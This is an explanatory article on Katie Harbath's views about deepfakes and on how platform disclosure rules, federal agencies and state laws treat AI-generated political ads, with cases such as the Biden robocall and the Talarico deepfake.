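# Katie Harbath on deepfakes, disclosure labels and the regulation of synthetic political media

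## Who Katie Harbath is and who she thinks should make the rules

Katie Harbath is an American consultant and writer on technology and elections. She began in Republican digital campaigning, then spent ten years at Facebook, where she led its global election work. Since 2021 she has advised technology companies, think tanks and policy organisations through her firm, Anchor Change, and written a newsletter of the same name. Much of her recent commentary is about AI-generated political images, video and audio, and who should set the rules for them.

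### From Republican campaigns to Facebook

Harbath said her career began in 2004, when she joined the Republican National Committee (RNC), and that she spent eight years as a digital campaigner. She was speaking at *Understanding the Information Environment of the 2024 Election*, a Council on Foreign Relations panel held days after the November 2024 vote. Aspen Digital's biography, *Katie Harbath*, also lists senior digital posts at the National Republican Senatorial Committee, which works to elect Republican senators, and at the DCI Group, a public affairs firm.

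According to Anchor Change's *Frequently Asked Questions*, Facebook hired Harbath because it needed someone with Republican credibility whom Democrats would also trust, and she ran the company's global election work for the full decade. At the Council panel she gave narrower dates, 2013 to 2019, which are probably safer to use. She built a team of about thirty people to manage elections and helped build a slightly larger one to work with governments and elected officials, according to the University of Wisconsin's *Katie Harbath*. The Federalist Society's *Katie Harbath* also lists transparency features for political ads among her work. This is the part of her Facebook career closest to today's disclosure rules, the platform policies and laws that require political advertisers to say when an ad contains AI-made or altered material.

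Harbath's team, which worked with politicians, drew heavy criticism. In *Katie Harbath on the 'Collision' of Tech and Democracy*, Hendrix (2026) reminded her of a December 2017 Bloomberg report, which found that her team had placed employees inside Donald Trump's campaign, while Hillary Clinton's declined a similar offer, and had trained Rodrigo Duterte's campaign in the Philippines. Hendrix, who edits Tech Policy Press and has known Harbath for about a decade, said they had mostly sat on opposite sides of the table, and she agreed.

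Harbath told the Council panel that she had worked with many technology companies on the 2024 elections, so she comments on an industry that pays her. She also described herself there as a Republican, but qualified this heavily by saying she is a swing voter. Neither fact shows what she thinks of any particular rule. Her memoir, *Disrupting Politics*, came out on 6 October 2026.

### The first disputes over synthetic political ads

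Synthetic media are images, video or audio generated or substantially altered with AI or other digital tools. Much of this material deceives nobody. A deepfake is realistic synthetic media that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not say or do. A voice clone is AI-generated speech that imitates a particular person's voice, and whether it is a deepfake depends on how it is used. If a candidate has software read out her own speech in her own voice, the recording is not a deepfake, but it would be if a rival used the same software to make her confess to a crime.

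The first test cases came early in the 2024 presidential race, and the Harvard Cyberlaw Clinic (2023) listed several in a comment to the Federal Election Commission, which enforces federal campaign finance law. In April 2023 the RNC, Harbath's old employer, released an ad showing an AI-generated dystopia, and the clinic worried that viewers might think the events had happened. In May, Trump shared a manipulated video of CNN anchor Anderson Cooper. In July a political action committee, a group that raises and spends money on elections, ran an ad for Ron DeSantis in which a clone of Trump's voice spoke words he had never said aloud.

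These cases differ more than the word "deepfake" suggests. According to the clinic, the RNC's ad showed an imaginary world but didn't make a real person appear to say anything they hadn't said, so a rule aimed only at deepfakes would cover the DeSantis ad but not the RNC's.

The argument started with ads because campaigns have long edited real footage of opponents to make them look bad, and with the new tools they no longer need real footage. An ad also has a buyer and a seller whom a regulator can hold responsible, while an anonymous fake passed between private accounts may have neither.

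### Checks and balances

Harbath set out her general position on 10 February 2024 in Yang and Zahn's *Can social media companies safeguard the 2024 election against misinformation*, an interview for the PBS NewsHour. She called the labels that Meta, Facebook's parent company, had just announced for AI-generated images one of many important steps. About three weeks before the interview, voters in New Hampshire had received robocalls that used a clone of President Biden's voice.

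The interviewer, John Yang, asked whether self-policing by the platforms would be enough or government would have to step in. Harbath replied that everyone has a role, but the technology moves so fast that "you kind of have to start with self-regulation". She said government is "absolutely" needed too. She thinks nobody is quite comfortable with either technology companies or government in charge, so she would build a system of checks and balances that holds all of them accountable for their part in protecting elections.

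Harbath's first argument is about timing. A company can change its ad policy whenever it likes, while a legislature needs a majority and may then have to defend its law in court. That is a fair reason for platforms to act first, but it does not settle how long they should regulate themselves before government steps in. If speed justifies self-regulation, and the technology is still accelerating nearly three years later, government might never step in. Harbath avoids that conclusion by insisting that government make rules too, but she did not say what should prompt it to act, or whether its rules would replace the platforms' rules or add to them.

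The point about discomfort is weaker than it needs to be, because public distrust of both companies and governments does not show that either would write bad rules. A stronger argument is that both have a stake in political advertising. Platforms sell the ads and legislators appear in them, so legislators writing a law on deceptive campaign ads would be regulating ads that attack them.

Harbath's account of 2024 gives some evidence for this worry. At the Council on Foreign Relations panel, she said that the big platforms had kept large election teams but had tried to stay out of the political conversation, especially because of pressure from Republicans and others. They could not know who would win, so they tried to keep both parties happy. Such pressure is a form of political power that restrains the companies without a statute or a judge. Nobody restrains the politicians who apply it, and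 a system of checks and balances would have to address that.

Given her position, Harbath cannot consistently defend letting platforms alone decide or letting the law settle everything. She also has to want platforms to publish evidence of what they do, since outsiders cannot hold a company to account for a rule without knowing how the company applies it. She had already asked for this in Axios' *Researchers, activists try to get ahead of AI-driven election misinformation* (2023), where she said that platforms need metrics and should be ready to "show your work publicly".

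Harbath also has to accept mistakes. She told Yang that even defining what counts as political is very difficult, that nobody should expect perfection from the companies, and that a blunt approach takes down more legitimate speech than most people would want. She was speaking of platforms, but a crude statute would also sweep up legitimate ads, and it would be harder to amend than a platform policy.

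Harbath did not say who decides when platforms and governments disagree. A state might require a label on a parody that a platform would leave unlabeled, or an official might press a platform to remove an ad that its policy permits. Constitutional checks work because each branch holds a defined power. A president can veto a bill, a legislature can override the veto, and a court can strike down the resulting law. Harbath assigned no such power to anyone. American courts would presumably settle the dispute over the parody, but the official's request might never reach a court.

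She also did not say which government she meant. In the same interview she worried that companies put more money and effort into elections in the United States and the European Union, and into English, than into other places and languages. A stronger role for government would look different in a country whose rulers use control over campaign speech against their opponents.

Harbath's checks-and-balances argument doesn't say who should decide. A few minutes of television are too short to work out a full system of rules, but her other ideas don't fill the gap either. One of them comes close to identifying it. She uses the phrase "impossible tradeoffs" for choices in which every option has real drawbacks and there is no clean answer, but, as Anchor Change puts it, "someone has to decide anyway".

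By early 2026 she was giving ordinary users a larger role. According to the host's summary of *The Election Whisperer* (2026), a 17 February episode of the podcast Talkin‘ Politics & Religion Without Killin‘ Each Other, she had moved towards greater support for free speech and thinks that what algorithms amplify matters as much as what platforms remove. The summary also lists as a takeaway that community notes, the corrections that users write collectively, may work better than central fact-checking. The record of community notes in 2024 is discouraging. Renée DiResta, a Georgetown University researcher who shared the Council panel with Harbath, had spent Election Day following fraud rumours on X. Very few of the false claims she saw in one large forum there received a note, and some kept circulating long after officials had answered them.

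### "Panic responsibly" and the size of the threat

Harbath's motto is "panic responsibly", which Anchor Change describes as a way to handle high-stakes uncertainty. It argues that the risks in AI, elections and platform governance are real but panic is not a strategy, so people should stay clear about what matters, do the hard thinking before a crisis and keep moving when others freeze. In *Welcome to Anchor Change*, Harbath calls the motto the mission she shares with her subscribers, and she also uses it as the name of her merchandise shop.

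The motto is advice on how to act, and someone could follow it whether they thought a deepfake could swing a national election or thought deepfakes were only a nuisance. Harbath's view of the size of the threat has to be found in her statements from specific dates, in which she makes comparisons rather than estimating probabilities.

The early record of Harbath's views is thin. The makers of The Dynamist podcast billed the coming election as "a digital bloodbath" in their description of *Elections are so…Meta?* (2023), released on 28 June 2023, but they attributed no estimate to her. That September, in Tech Brew's *The Generative Elections* (2023), she talked mainly about preparation. She said that people would stress-test the platforms and that the platforms would revise their policies repeatedly. She added that campaigns abroad copy American ones, so what happened in the United States could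 have "very global consequences".

In the PBS interview five months later, she declined to say whether the country was more or less vulnerable than in 2020, calling it "just different". She said AI added a new challenge to older ones, such as foreign interference and the transparency of political ads, and that "we just don't know" whether the platforms were ready.

After the vote, Harbath told the Council on Foreign Relations panel that AI was to the 2024 election what social media had been to the 2008 election. She expected campaigns to use it far more within four years, to model voters, make ads and decide which ads to buy, and she warned her listeners not to "fight the last war". On 11 December 2024 she published a newsletter post about that year's campaigns whose title named AI, streaming and emotional politics. Its subtitle made a broader claim, calling the election the tipping point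 for digital dominance in American politics.

Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, also found that AI had mattered less in 2024 than many had predicted. They argue that it had no large effects, that traditional sources of influence overshadowed the effects it did have, and that people have overestimated its influence on election outcomes. Harbath's comparison with 2008 suggests a different lesson, that 2024 was early in campaigns' use of AI. Her forecast is compatible with their findings, because campaigns could use AI for everything she listed without changing many votes. She also described the coming shift as full of opportunity.

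A year later her tone was sharper. In *The 10 Political Digital Trends I’m Watching for 2026*, published just after the November 2025 elections, Harbath wrote that the "AI video gloves are off". She argued that campaigns needed more content because there were more platforms, and that AI could supply it. She expected them to use AI video mainly for attacks, and expected party committees and super PACs to use it more than candidates' own campaigns. (Super PACs may raise unlimited sums but may not coordinate their spending with a candidate.) She wrote that this would raise "tricky questions" about disclosure and about whether platforms could detect undisclosed AI video. She also predicted that AI companies' bans on political use would not last.

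On PBS, Harbath had spoken of "nefarious" interference still to come. In that forecast, the likely makers of hostile synthetic media are ordinary American political organisations, of the kind that once employed her. They are easier for a regulator to reach than a foreign troll farm because they have lawyers and public spending reports, but they also have allies in the legislature.

During 2026 Harbath wrote mostly about the people who have to make the rules. In *Coming this week*, which introduced a series on how the major platforms were preparing for the midterms, she warned that "the tradeoffs are harder, the stakes are higher" and that the methods of 2020 would not work. She disclosed that the AI model Claude had drafted one instalment, *The Impossible Tradeoffs*, from her notes and her answers to its questions, so the instalment's wording is weaker evidence of her views than an interview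 is. Later in the year, in *Replay*, the introduction to a webinar on her poll of likely voters, she wrote that the platforms were updating their policies but enforcement lagged.

When Hendrix asked her about the memoir soon after the midterms, she turned from Facebook's past to AI. She said that people can decide with good intentions and the best information they have and still get an outcome they did not expect, and that those now making decisions about AI do not know how those decisions will look many years later. The February podcast had given an example from her years at Facebook. In 2010 the company introduced Open Graph, which opened its data to outside developers, and that decision led to the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that obtained data on millions of Facebook users.

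## What Meta and Google require of political advertisers

Google announced a disclosure rule for election ads in September 2023, and Meta announced one for political and social issue ads that November. Both rules require advertisers to declare certain kinds of synthetic media so that viewers can be told about them, but neither bans deepfakes. No federal law required either rule, so both are examples of the self-regulation that Harbath thought had to come first.

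Google's *Updates to Political content policy (September 2023)* (2023) set mid-November 2023 as the starting date for Google's rule. Meta's rule took effect on 11 January 2024, according to Meta's *Government and nonprofits*. Both companies have since changed their terms, and Meta's 2026 changes are more important than Google's.

### Which ads the rules cover

As of March 2026, Google's *Political content* policy defined a US election ad as one that features a current holder of a federal, state or territorial office, a candidate for one, a party at any of those levels, or a state or territorial ballot measure. Only advertisers whose identity Google has verified may run such ads in the United States. The definition does not include issues, or candidates for mayor or city council.

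Meta's definition of a political ad is much wider than Google's. As of late November 2026, Meta's *Ads about Social Issues, Elections or Politics* covered any ad by, for or about a candidate, political figure, party or political action committee, any ad about an election or referendum, and any ad about a social issue in the place where it runs. An AI-made ad about immigration that named no politician, party or ballot measure would fall under Meta's rule but not Google's.

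### What an advertiser has to declare

Google requires political advertisers to declare synthetic media and digital alterations that "inauthentically" show people or events, whether those are real or only look real. Its two examples are making a person appear to say or do something they didn't, and altering footage of a real event or generating a realistic scene that never took place. Google exempts edits that are "inconsequential to the claims made in the ad", such as resizing, cropping, colour correction, red-eye removal and background changes that do not create a realistic depiction of actual events.

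Meta's rule applies to photorealistic images and video and realistic-sounding audio. Advertisers must declare a deepfake, a realistic-looking person who does not exist, a realistic event that did not happen, altered footage of a real event, or a recreation of an event that allegedly occurred. When Meta announced the rule, Fortune (2023) reported that advertisers could use AI to resize or sharpen an image without declaring it.

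The two tests can produce different results for the same ad. Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, mentions that campaigns now use AI in place of stock footage, such as a clip of a handshake. If the people shaking hands look real but do not exist, Meta's wording covers the clip, while Google's probably does not unless the handshake matters to what the ad claims.

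Meta has since narrowed its rule. At first, advertisers had to declare realistic material that they had created or altered "by AI or other methods". In the revision that introduced automatic detection from 1 June 2026, Meta replaced its general wording about digital alteration with "created or edited using third-party generative AI tools". The original rule would have covered a video of a genuine speech that an editor had cut with ordinary software so that the speaker seemed to confess to a crime. Meta's current wording doesn't cover such a video, but Google's rule still does, because it includes digitally altered content of any kind.

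The words "third-party" in Meta's disclosure rule leave out the company's own AI tools. In November 2023 this would not have affected political advertisers, because Meta had just barred them from using its AI software, along with advertisers in health, housing and financial services, according to GZERO Media's *New rules for political ads*. Meta's current policy on political ads doesn't mention the bar. If Meta has lifted it or later does, a campaign could make a deepfake with Meta's tools and not have to disclose it under this rule. *AI disclosure in ads*, a guide by the marketing agency Browser Media, describes a separate Meta scheme for ad images made with those tools, which might cover some of these cases.

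### Labels, ad libraries and penalties

At first Google left advertisers to write and place their own labels. Google's *Update to our policy on Disclosure requirements for synthetic content (July 2024)* (2024) added a checkbox to the campaign settings. When an advertiser ticks it, Google generates a label inside the ad for three formats: feeds and Shorts (YouTube's brief vertical videos) on mobile phones, and in-stream video on phones, computers and television screens. For every other format, the advertiser must tick the box and also supply a clear and conspicuous label, such as "This image does not depict real events." Google revised its guidance on election ad disclosures again in July 2025, but the checkbox and the automatic labels for those three formats were still in place in March 2026.

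Google labels an ad automatically only if the advertiser ticks the disclosure box. Otherwise, the ad gets no label unless Google detects the synthetic content by other means.

Meta has gone further on this point. It still requires advertisers to declare synthetic media, but since June it has also used software to detect material made with third-party AI tools. When the software detects some, Meta adds an "AI Info" label to the "About this Ad" panel, which viewers open from the ad's three-dot menu. This is a poor place for a warning because few people watching a fifteen-second attack ad will open a menu to find out how it was made, and the ads that most need a warning are those whose makers declared nothing.

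Meta also promised in 2023 to record an ad's use of AI in its ad library, the public archive of political ads on its platforms. This record may be more useful than the label, because journalists and opponents can search the archive after an ad has run. Google has a political ad archive too, but its disclosure rule doesn't commit it to recording the declaration there.

Meta rejects an ad if it decides that the advertiser failed to declare synthetic media as required. It says repeated failures "may result in penalties" but does not specify them. Google gives at least seven days' warning before it suspends an account, so an advertiser who first breaks the rule in the last week of a campaign cannot be suspended for it before the vote, although Google can still stop the ad. Google also warns that it may disclose information about an offender's account and political ads to the public or to government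 agencies.

### Labels on ordinary posts

In February 2024, a month after its ad rule took effect, Meta announced that it would label AI-generated images in ordinary posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. These posts don't go through ad review, so Meta cannot rely on the arrangements it uses for ads.

When Harbath praised Meta's labels in her interview with Yang and Zahn, she was referring to this plan, not the ad rules. She does not appear to have assessed either 2023 ad rule in her newsletter.

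Campaigns can also avoid the checkbox by posting a deepfake instead of running it as an ad, and hoping that supporters spread it. Harvard's Ash Center pointed out in 2023 that videos that campaigns post without paying for promotion face essentially no rules beyond simple disclaimers, even if millions of people share them. It also said that campaigns get around the rules on paid advertising by paying influencers to post for them.

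### Harbath's argument about enforcement

Harbath made her fullest statement on enforcement in the same interview, when Yang asked about a different kind of ad. Meta and YouTube had begun to accept ads that questioned the result of the 2020 election, but Meta still refused ads that questioned current or future elections. Yang asked whether that was too fine a distinction.

She replied that policies like these are "all about nuance and trade offs", and that the hard decisions, disagreements and enforcement problems arise over fine distinctions. She gave her warnings about defining "political", expecting perfection and using blunt rules in the same answer.

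Meta's and Google's policies support Harbath's point about bluntness. Both companies now refuse nearly all political ads in the European Union, as well as ads about state and local elections in Washington state. Such rules require far fewer fine distinctions, but they block a candidate who wants to advertise an honest speech as well as one who wants to run a deepfake. Harbath noted that TikTok had decided not to allow any political ads.

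Her argument was about taking speech down, so it applies less well to disclosure rules, which let advertisers keep running ads with synthetic media if they declare it. A mistaken label does some harm by casting doubt on genuine footage, but much less than a mistaken removal, so a platform can reasonably enforce a labelling rule more strictly than a ban. The exception is when Meta rejects ads for being undeclared, because a wrong decision keeps a legitimate ad off the platform, at least until the advertiser corrects the declaration or wins an appeal.

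How hard it is to define "political" also depends on the rule. Google has largely avoided the problem by listing offices, parties and ballot measures, but its rule therefore misses issue ads altogether. Meta's task is harder because it chose to include social issues.

In 2026, Harbath complained in Anchor Change's *AI, Voters, and the 2026 Midterms* that enforcement lags. This is more critical than what she said in 2024 but consistent with it, since a company could do much better than it does now without being perfect. She named no platform and gave no example there, so her judgement needs outside evidence.

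### The case against voluntary rules

When Google announced its rule, Senator Amy Klobuchar welcomed it but said that voluntary commitments were not enough to keep companies that sell ads in check, Quartz reported. She had already introduced a bill that would require a disclaimer on political ads containing AI-generated images or video.

The history of the ad libraries gives her some support. Axios (2023) attributed Meta's library partly to momentum behind the Honest Ads Act, a bill to extend disclosure requirements to online political ads. Meta built the library in its own way, Google followed with its archive, and Twitter, now X, offered the public little. This suggests that the prospect of a law can prompt companies to act, but that each company decides how much to do.

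Meta's 2026 revision is better evidence against Harbath's argument from speed, because it shows that a company can weaken a rule as quickly as it can write one. In the middle of an election year, Meta stopped requiring advertisers to declare realistic fakes made without AI, and it could do so without anyone else's vote.

There is also evidence that platforms have failed to enforce their own ad policies. In 2024 ISD, which researches extremism and disinformation, examined election ads on several platforms and found ads that broke the platforms' rules on all of them except Snap. The study concerned false election claims more than synthetic media, but the companies use ad review to enforce their rules on both.

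Voters may want more than disclosure. A survey by the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants found that 95% of likely voters think it unacceptable for a campaign to make an AI video of an opponent saying something they never said, according to *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026). The disclosure rules allow an advertiser to run such a video if it ticks the disclosure box.

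### How many AI ads carried labels in 2026

Most of the 2026 figures on AI ads come from the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising. In May, its *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) put spending on ads made or enhanced with AI at $19.7 million or more. By 4 September, when it published *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026), the group had found 164 such ads and just under $80 million in spending. Its next count, which ran to 11 October, reached 220 ads and $137 million. Greenwood and Rogelberg both report that count, so their articles do not independently confirm it.

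The latest total for campaign spending on promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms is $187 million. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, credits the figure to Poynter, a journalism institute, without naming who compiled it, and says it is more than 3,000 times the amount spent in the 2024 cycle. That fits Wesleyan's figure of less than $50,000 for 2024, so the new total may also come from Wesleyan. The multiple sounds more alarming than it should because the 2024 figure was so small. Spending on all political ads had passed $7 billion by late October, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races in Kansas, Iowa, Michigan, Nebraska* (2026), which makes the AI ads less than 3% of the total.

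In September, 69% of the AI ads that Wesleyan found had no label, and those ads accounted for 78% of the spending. That works out to an average of about $550,000 per ad without a label and about $345,000 per ad with one. In October, only 27% of the ads had a label.

The true share of AI ads with labels is probably even lower. Wesleyan's researchers find AI ads by following news reports, watching for AI visuals and searching for ads that disclose AI use. The last method finds only labelled ads, and all three may miss subtle, undisclosed AI edits. The group calls its totals an undercount.

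But these figures do not measure how well Meta and Google enforce their rules. Wesleyan counts ads on broadcast television, streaming services and digital platforms together, and the companies' rules do not apply to ads on local television stations. Its researchers also look for a disclaimer in the ad itself, so they could miss a label that Google adds on YouTube after a campaign ticks its checkbox. Some of the 220 ads may contain only AI edits that the platforms exempt. In *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, Franz and Ridout (2026), two of the project's directors, connect the missing labels with the patchwork of state laws.

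A fair test of enforcement would compare the AI ads that ran on each platform with those that advertisers declared, then count how many undeclared ads the company caught. Neither company gives these numbers in its policy. Harbath asked platforms for such metrics in 2023, and without them her judgement that enforcement lags is plausible but unproven.

*The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) describes a series of ads from the Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican super PAC, with deepfakes of the Democratic senator Jon Ossoff getting beauty treatments. The ads do not disclose their use of AI, and Georgia law does not require them to. But if the fund paid to run them on YouTube, Google's rule required it to tick the disclosure box, because the ads show a sitting senator doing things he did not do. Meta's rule would apply just as clearly if the ads ran on Facebook.

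In Michigan, a super PAC called Front Line Action used both a written and a spoken label on an ad that put the Democratic Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed into a fabricated family photo. So a label doesn't have to be a burden, even on a harsh attack ad.

It is harder to judge whether a Pennsylvania ad has a "clear and conspicuous" label in Google's sense. Stacy Garrity, the Republican candidate for governor, ran an ad in which an AI-generated Governor Josh Shapiro says that it "was created with AI, thanks to big, beautiful data centers". Viewers who catch the line learn that the ad is synthetic, but deciding whether it meets Google's standard requires the sort of fine distinction Harbath had in mind. The Ossoff ads raise no such difficulty, and if they ran undeclared on either platform, she could not attribute that to the problem of defining what is political.

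## Federal and state rules on political deepfakes

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters there received a robocall in what sounded like President Biden's voice. The call did not pass through an ad platform, so platforms' disclosure rules did not apply to it. Federal and state authorities had to respond under existing laws.

### The New Hampshire robocall

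The call opened with a Biden catchphrase, "What a bunch of malarkey!" The voice then asked Democrats to save their votes for November and told them that voting on Tuesday would only help Republicans elect Donald Trump, according to Poynter (2024). In fact, voting in a primary does not stop anyone from voting in the general election.

Steve Kramer, a political consultant from New Orleans, admitted orchestrating the call. He had been working for Dean Phillips, a congressman challenging Biden for the nomination, but acted without Phillips's knowledge, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. A magician named Paul Carpenter made the recording for $150. Kramer told Ramer (2024) that he had wanted to warn people about the misuse of AI, not to influence the primary.

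New Hampshire prosecutors charged Kramer with 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 counts of impersonating a candidate. He repeated his explanation to the jury, which acquitted him on every count on 13 June 2025 (NHPR, *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty*, 2025). Juries don't give reasons, so it is unclear whether the jurors believed him or thought the state's laws did not cover what he had done.

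In the civil cases, by contrast, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telephone networks, fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024. Lingo Telecom, the company that carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million, half of what the FCC had first sought, according to WBUR (2024).

The FCC fined Kramer under the Truth in Caller ID Act for falsifying the caller ID so that the calls seemed to come from a prominent local Democrat. He could have broken the same law using a human impressionist instead of AI.

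### How robocall law came to cover AI voices

On 8 February 2024, the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. The act already restricted calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice", so the commission did not need a new statute. It had asked for public comment in November 2023, before the New Hampshire calls, according to Fortune (2024).

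Under the ruling, anyone who makes robocalls with an AI voice needs the recipients' express consent and must tell them who is calling, as LexBlog explains. Recipients can sue for up to $1,500 per unlawful call.

The consent must come from the person who receives the call, not the person whose voice is cloned. A campaign would therefore not break the consent rule by playing a clone of its opponent's voice to supporters who had agreed to receive its robocalls, although it might break other laws. A candidate who used a clone of her own voice to call people's mobile phones without their consent would break the rule even if everything the clone said was true. The ruling protects people from unwanted calls, so it prevents deception only in those calls.

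The FCC's ruling also covers only phone calls, so it does not apply to a voice clone in a television spot, a podcast ad or a Facebook video. The FCC could not simply extend the ruling to the internet because, as Schneier on Security's *AI and the 2024 US Elections* points out, it has no jurisdiction over streaming, social media or web ads.

### Why there is no federal deepfake rule

In July 2024 the FCC proposed a disclosure rule, not a ban, for political ads on television and radio, which it regulates. The rule would have required the ads to disclose any use of AI, and the companies that file information about them with the commission to report it, according to Iyer (2024), in *FCC Proposes AI Disclosure Rules for Political Ads, Implementation Uncertain*.

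Two of the five commissioners dissented. One of them, Brendan Carr (2024), in *Statement of Commissioner Brendan Carr, Dissenting*, called the proposal a plan backed by the Democratic National Committee to change the rules "at the eleventh hour". Carr became the FCC's chairman in January 2025, and the proposal has not advanced. Federal law still did not regulate deepfakes in political ads in June 2026, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley.

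According to Holtzman Vogel's *FCC Regulation of AI-Generated Political Ads Could Go into Effect This Cycle*, the FCC had said that the Federal Election Commission (FEC) could regulate AI in online ads for federal candidates, and that its own proposal would apply where the FEC could not act. But the FEC declined to regulate AI in those ads.

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, petitioned the FEC to write a rule on deepfakes. The commission received more than 2,000 comments and deliberated for nearly a year. In September 2024 it instead issued an interpretive rule, a form of guidance that does not bind campaigns. The guidance confirmed that the existing law against fraudulent misrepresentation applies "irrespective of the technology used", as The Regulatory Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Campaigns* (2024) recounts. That wording suggests the commission saw no need for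 a new rule because the law already covers fraud by any means, including AI.

The FEC did not say whether a deepfake of a candidate counts as fraudulent misrepresentation, and left the question to be settled case by case. A campaign that wants to know whether its ad is lawful therefore has to wait for a case against someone else. The law is also narrow, since it mainly stops candidates and their agents from fraudulently posing as an opponent on a matter that damages the opponent.

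Both agencies had some reason for caution. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes, and *State and Regulatory Agency Approaches to Limiting Deepfakes in Political Advertising* (2025) treats that decision as a further limit on what either agency could do. A deepfake rule based on an old fraud statute would have been easy to challenge in court.

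Congress could remove the doubt, but it hasn't. It has banned publishing sexually explicit images without the subject's consent, including AI forgeries. Neither chamber has taken up rules for AI images outside sexual abuse, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Drives States to Act as Federal Rules Lag*. In September 2026, Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* described federal legislation as "essentially nonexistent".

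### What the states require

Texas and California passed the first state laws on political deepfakes in 2019. Most of the states that followed required labels. California's AB 2355, for example, requires political committees, but not individual citizens, to add the words "Ad generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence" to their ads. Colorado and Washington also require a label in the file's metadata.

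A 2019 Texas law makes it a crime to create a deepfake video with intent to deceive and have it published within 30 days of an election, if the purpose is to hurt a candidate or influence the result. The maximum penalty is a year in jail. Minnesota also bans deepfakes near an election, and a label is no defence there, according to WashU Law's *Political Media*.

Maryland went further in 2026 with a year-round ban on synthetic media that realistically impersonates someone with intent to deceive voters. Only the state can enforce it, whereas in most states a candidate shown in a deepfake can sue whoever paid for the ad. A few states, including Montana and Virginia, treat a person's face and voice almost as property, so a candidate can sue over unauthorised use much as a company would over its trademark.

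Before the midterms, 29 states had election deepfake laws in effect, and courts had permanently blocked the laws of two more, California and Hawaii. AInauten's *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* cites these figures from the National Conference of State Legislatures. The total of 31 states that have passed such laws is consistent with Wiley's "more than 30" in June.

The count by state lists California as blocked, although the rulings there concerned two other laws, not AB 2355. It also doesn't show when each law applies. Many apply only during a set period near an election, typically 60 to 120 days according to WashU Law, so for much of the year fewer than 29 states restrict political deepfakes.

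The argument for restricting deepfakes only in a window before an election is that a fake does the most damage when nobody has time to answer it. Dan Weiner of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, made this point in Michigan Public's *AI fakes raise election risks as lawmakers and tech companies scramble*, citing Slovakia, where faked audio of a candidate discussing vote-rigging spread days before the 2023 election. A short window also restricts less speech, which matters if the law is challenged in court. But fundraising starts long before the window opens, and many voters have already formed an impression of a candidate by the time it does.

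### Why courts blocked the California and Hawaii laws

California passed AB 2355 and two more ambitious laws in 2024. AB 2655 would have barred websites from posting deceptive political material during campaign seasons, and AB 2839 prohibited anyone from knowingly distributing election communications with certain "materially deceptive content". According to FIRE, a free-speech organisation, the legislation was partly a response to an AI-altered video parodying Kamala Harris.

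Federal judge John Mendez struck down AB 2655 and AB 2839 for different reasons. CalMatters (2025) reported that at a hearing in August 2025 he rejected AB 2655 because the platforms "don't have anything to do with these videos". Federal law generally shields platforms from liability for what their users post. He called AB 2839 "a censorship law" and said that it could not survive.

The ruling on AB 2839 is more important for other states because it was based on the First Amendment. A law that restricts political speech because of its content must serve a compelling interest and restrict no more speech than necessary. The court accepted that protecting elections is a compelling interest. California cited the Biden robocalls and argued that AB 2839 merely extended older laws against defamation and fraud. AEI's *Babylon Bee 1, California 0* explains that the court disagreed because the law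 applied even when no one had suffered actual harm.

Less information is available about Hawaii. Wiley's alert attributes the defeats in Hawaii and California to the laws' lack of exemptions for satire. This explanation simplifies the California case, but it identifies a defect that a legislature can fix.

Free-speech advocates object on principle as well as to the drafting. FIRE argues that the First Amendment has no general exception for misinformation, and quotes Justice Robert Jackson's view that "every person must be his own watchman for truth". Weiner, who supports some regulation, accepts much of this. He said that government generally can't prohibit lying just because it is lying, and that no truth-in-advertising rule applies to political ads.

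Supporters of the laws reply that voters can't guard against fakes that look and sound real. Robert Weissman, co-president of Public Citizen, said in the group's *Talarico Deepfake Proves Urgent Need for Federal AI Protections* that voters have "no realistic way" to tell such fakes from real video. This argument works for convincing fakes but not for obvious jokes, so it supports a narrower law than AB 2839, one that covers realistic deepfakes and leaves parody alone.

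It also supports labels more readily than bans, because a label gives viewers the missing fact and lets the ad run. Stewart and Littau's *The Right to Lie with AI?* (2025) examines the state laws under the First Amendment. In First Amendment Watch's *Does the First Amendment Protect Political Deepfakes?*, the two scholars said that mandatory labels are the most effective approach likely to survive a First Amendment challenge. Holtzman Vogel's *Don't California My Arizona* similarly recommends Arizona's combination of narrow disclosure rules and civil remedies. A legislature that wants its law to last therefore has a strong reason to choose labels, although viewers may not notice or understand them.

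### The Talarico ad

On 11 March 2026 the National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC) released an 85-second deepfake of James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the Senate in Texas. The committee used AI to show him speaking into the camera and reading out excerpts from his old tweets on race, religion and transgender issues.

The tweets in the ad were real, but the fake Talarico also admires them, with remarks such as "oh, this one is so touching". Dale writes in *Republicans release AI deepfake of James Talarico as phony videos proliferate* that there is no evidence the real Talarico said anything of the kind. A person familiar with the committee's thinking defended the ad by saying "these are Talarico's real words", but had no comment on the added remarks.

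A narrator introduces the video as a "dramatic reading", and the words "AI GENERATED" are on screen for almost all of it. For more than a minute they are small, faint and in a bottom corner. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at Berkeley, told Dale he didn't notice them the first time he watched.

No federal rule required even that much. The FCC's ruling applied only to phone calls, and its broadcast proposal, which was never adopted, would not have covered an online video. The FCC had left online ads about federal candidates, like this one, to the FEC. Under the FEC's guidance, someone could complain of fraudulent misrepresentation, but the complaint would probably be weak because the NRSC is a party committee, not a rival candidate, and it put its own logo on the ad beneath the AI notice.

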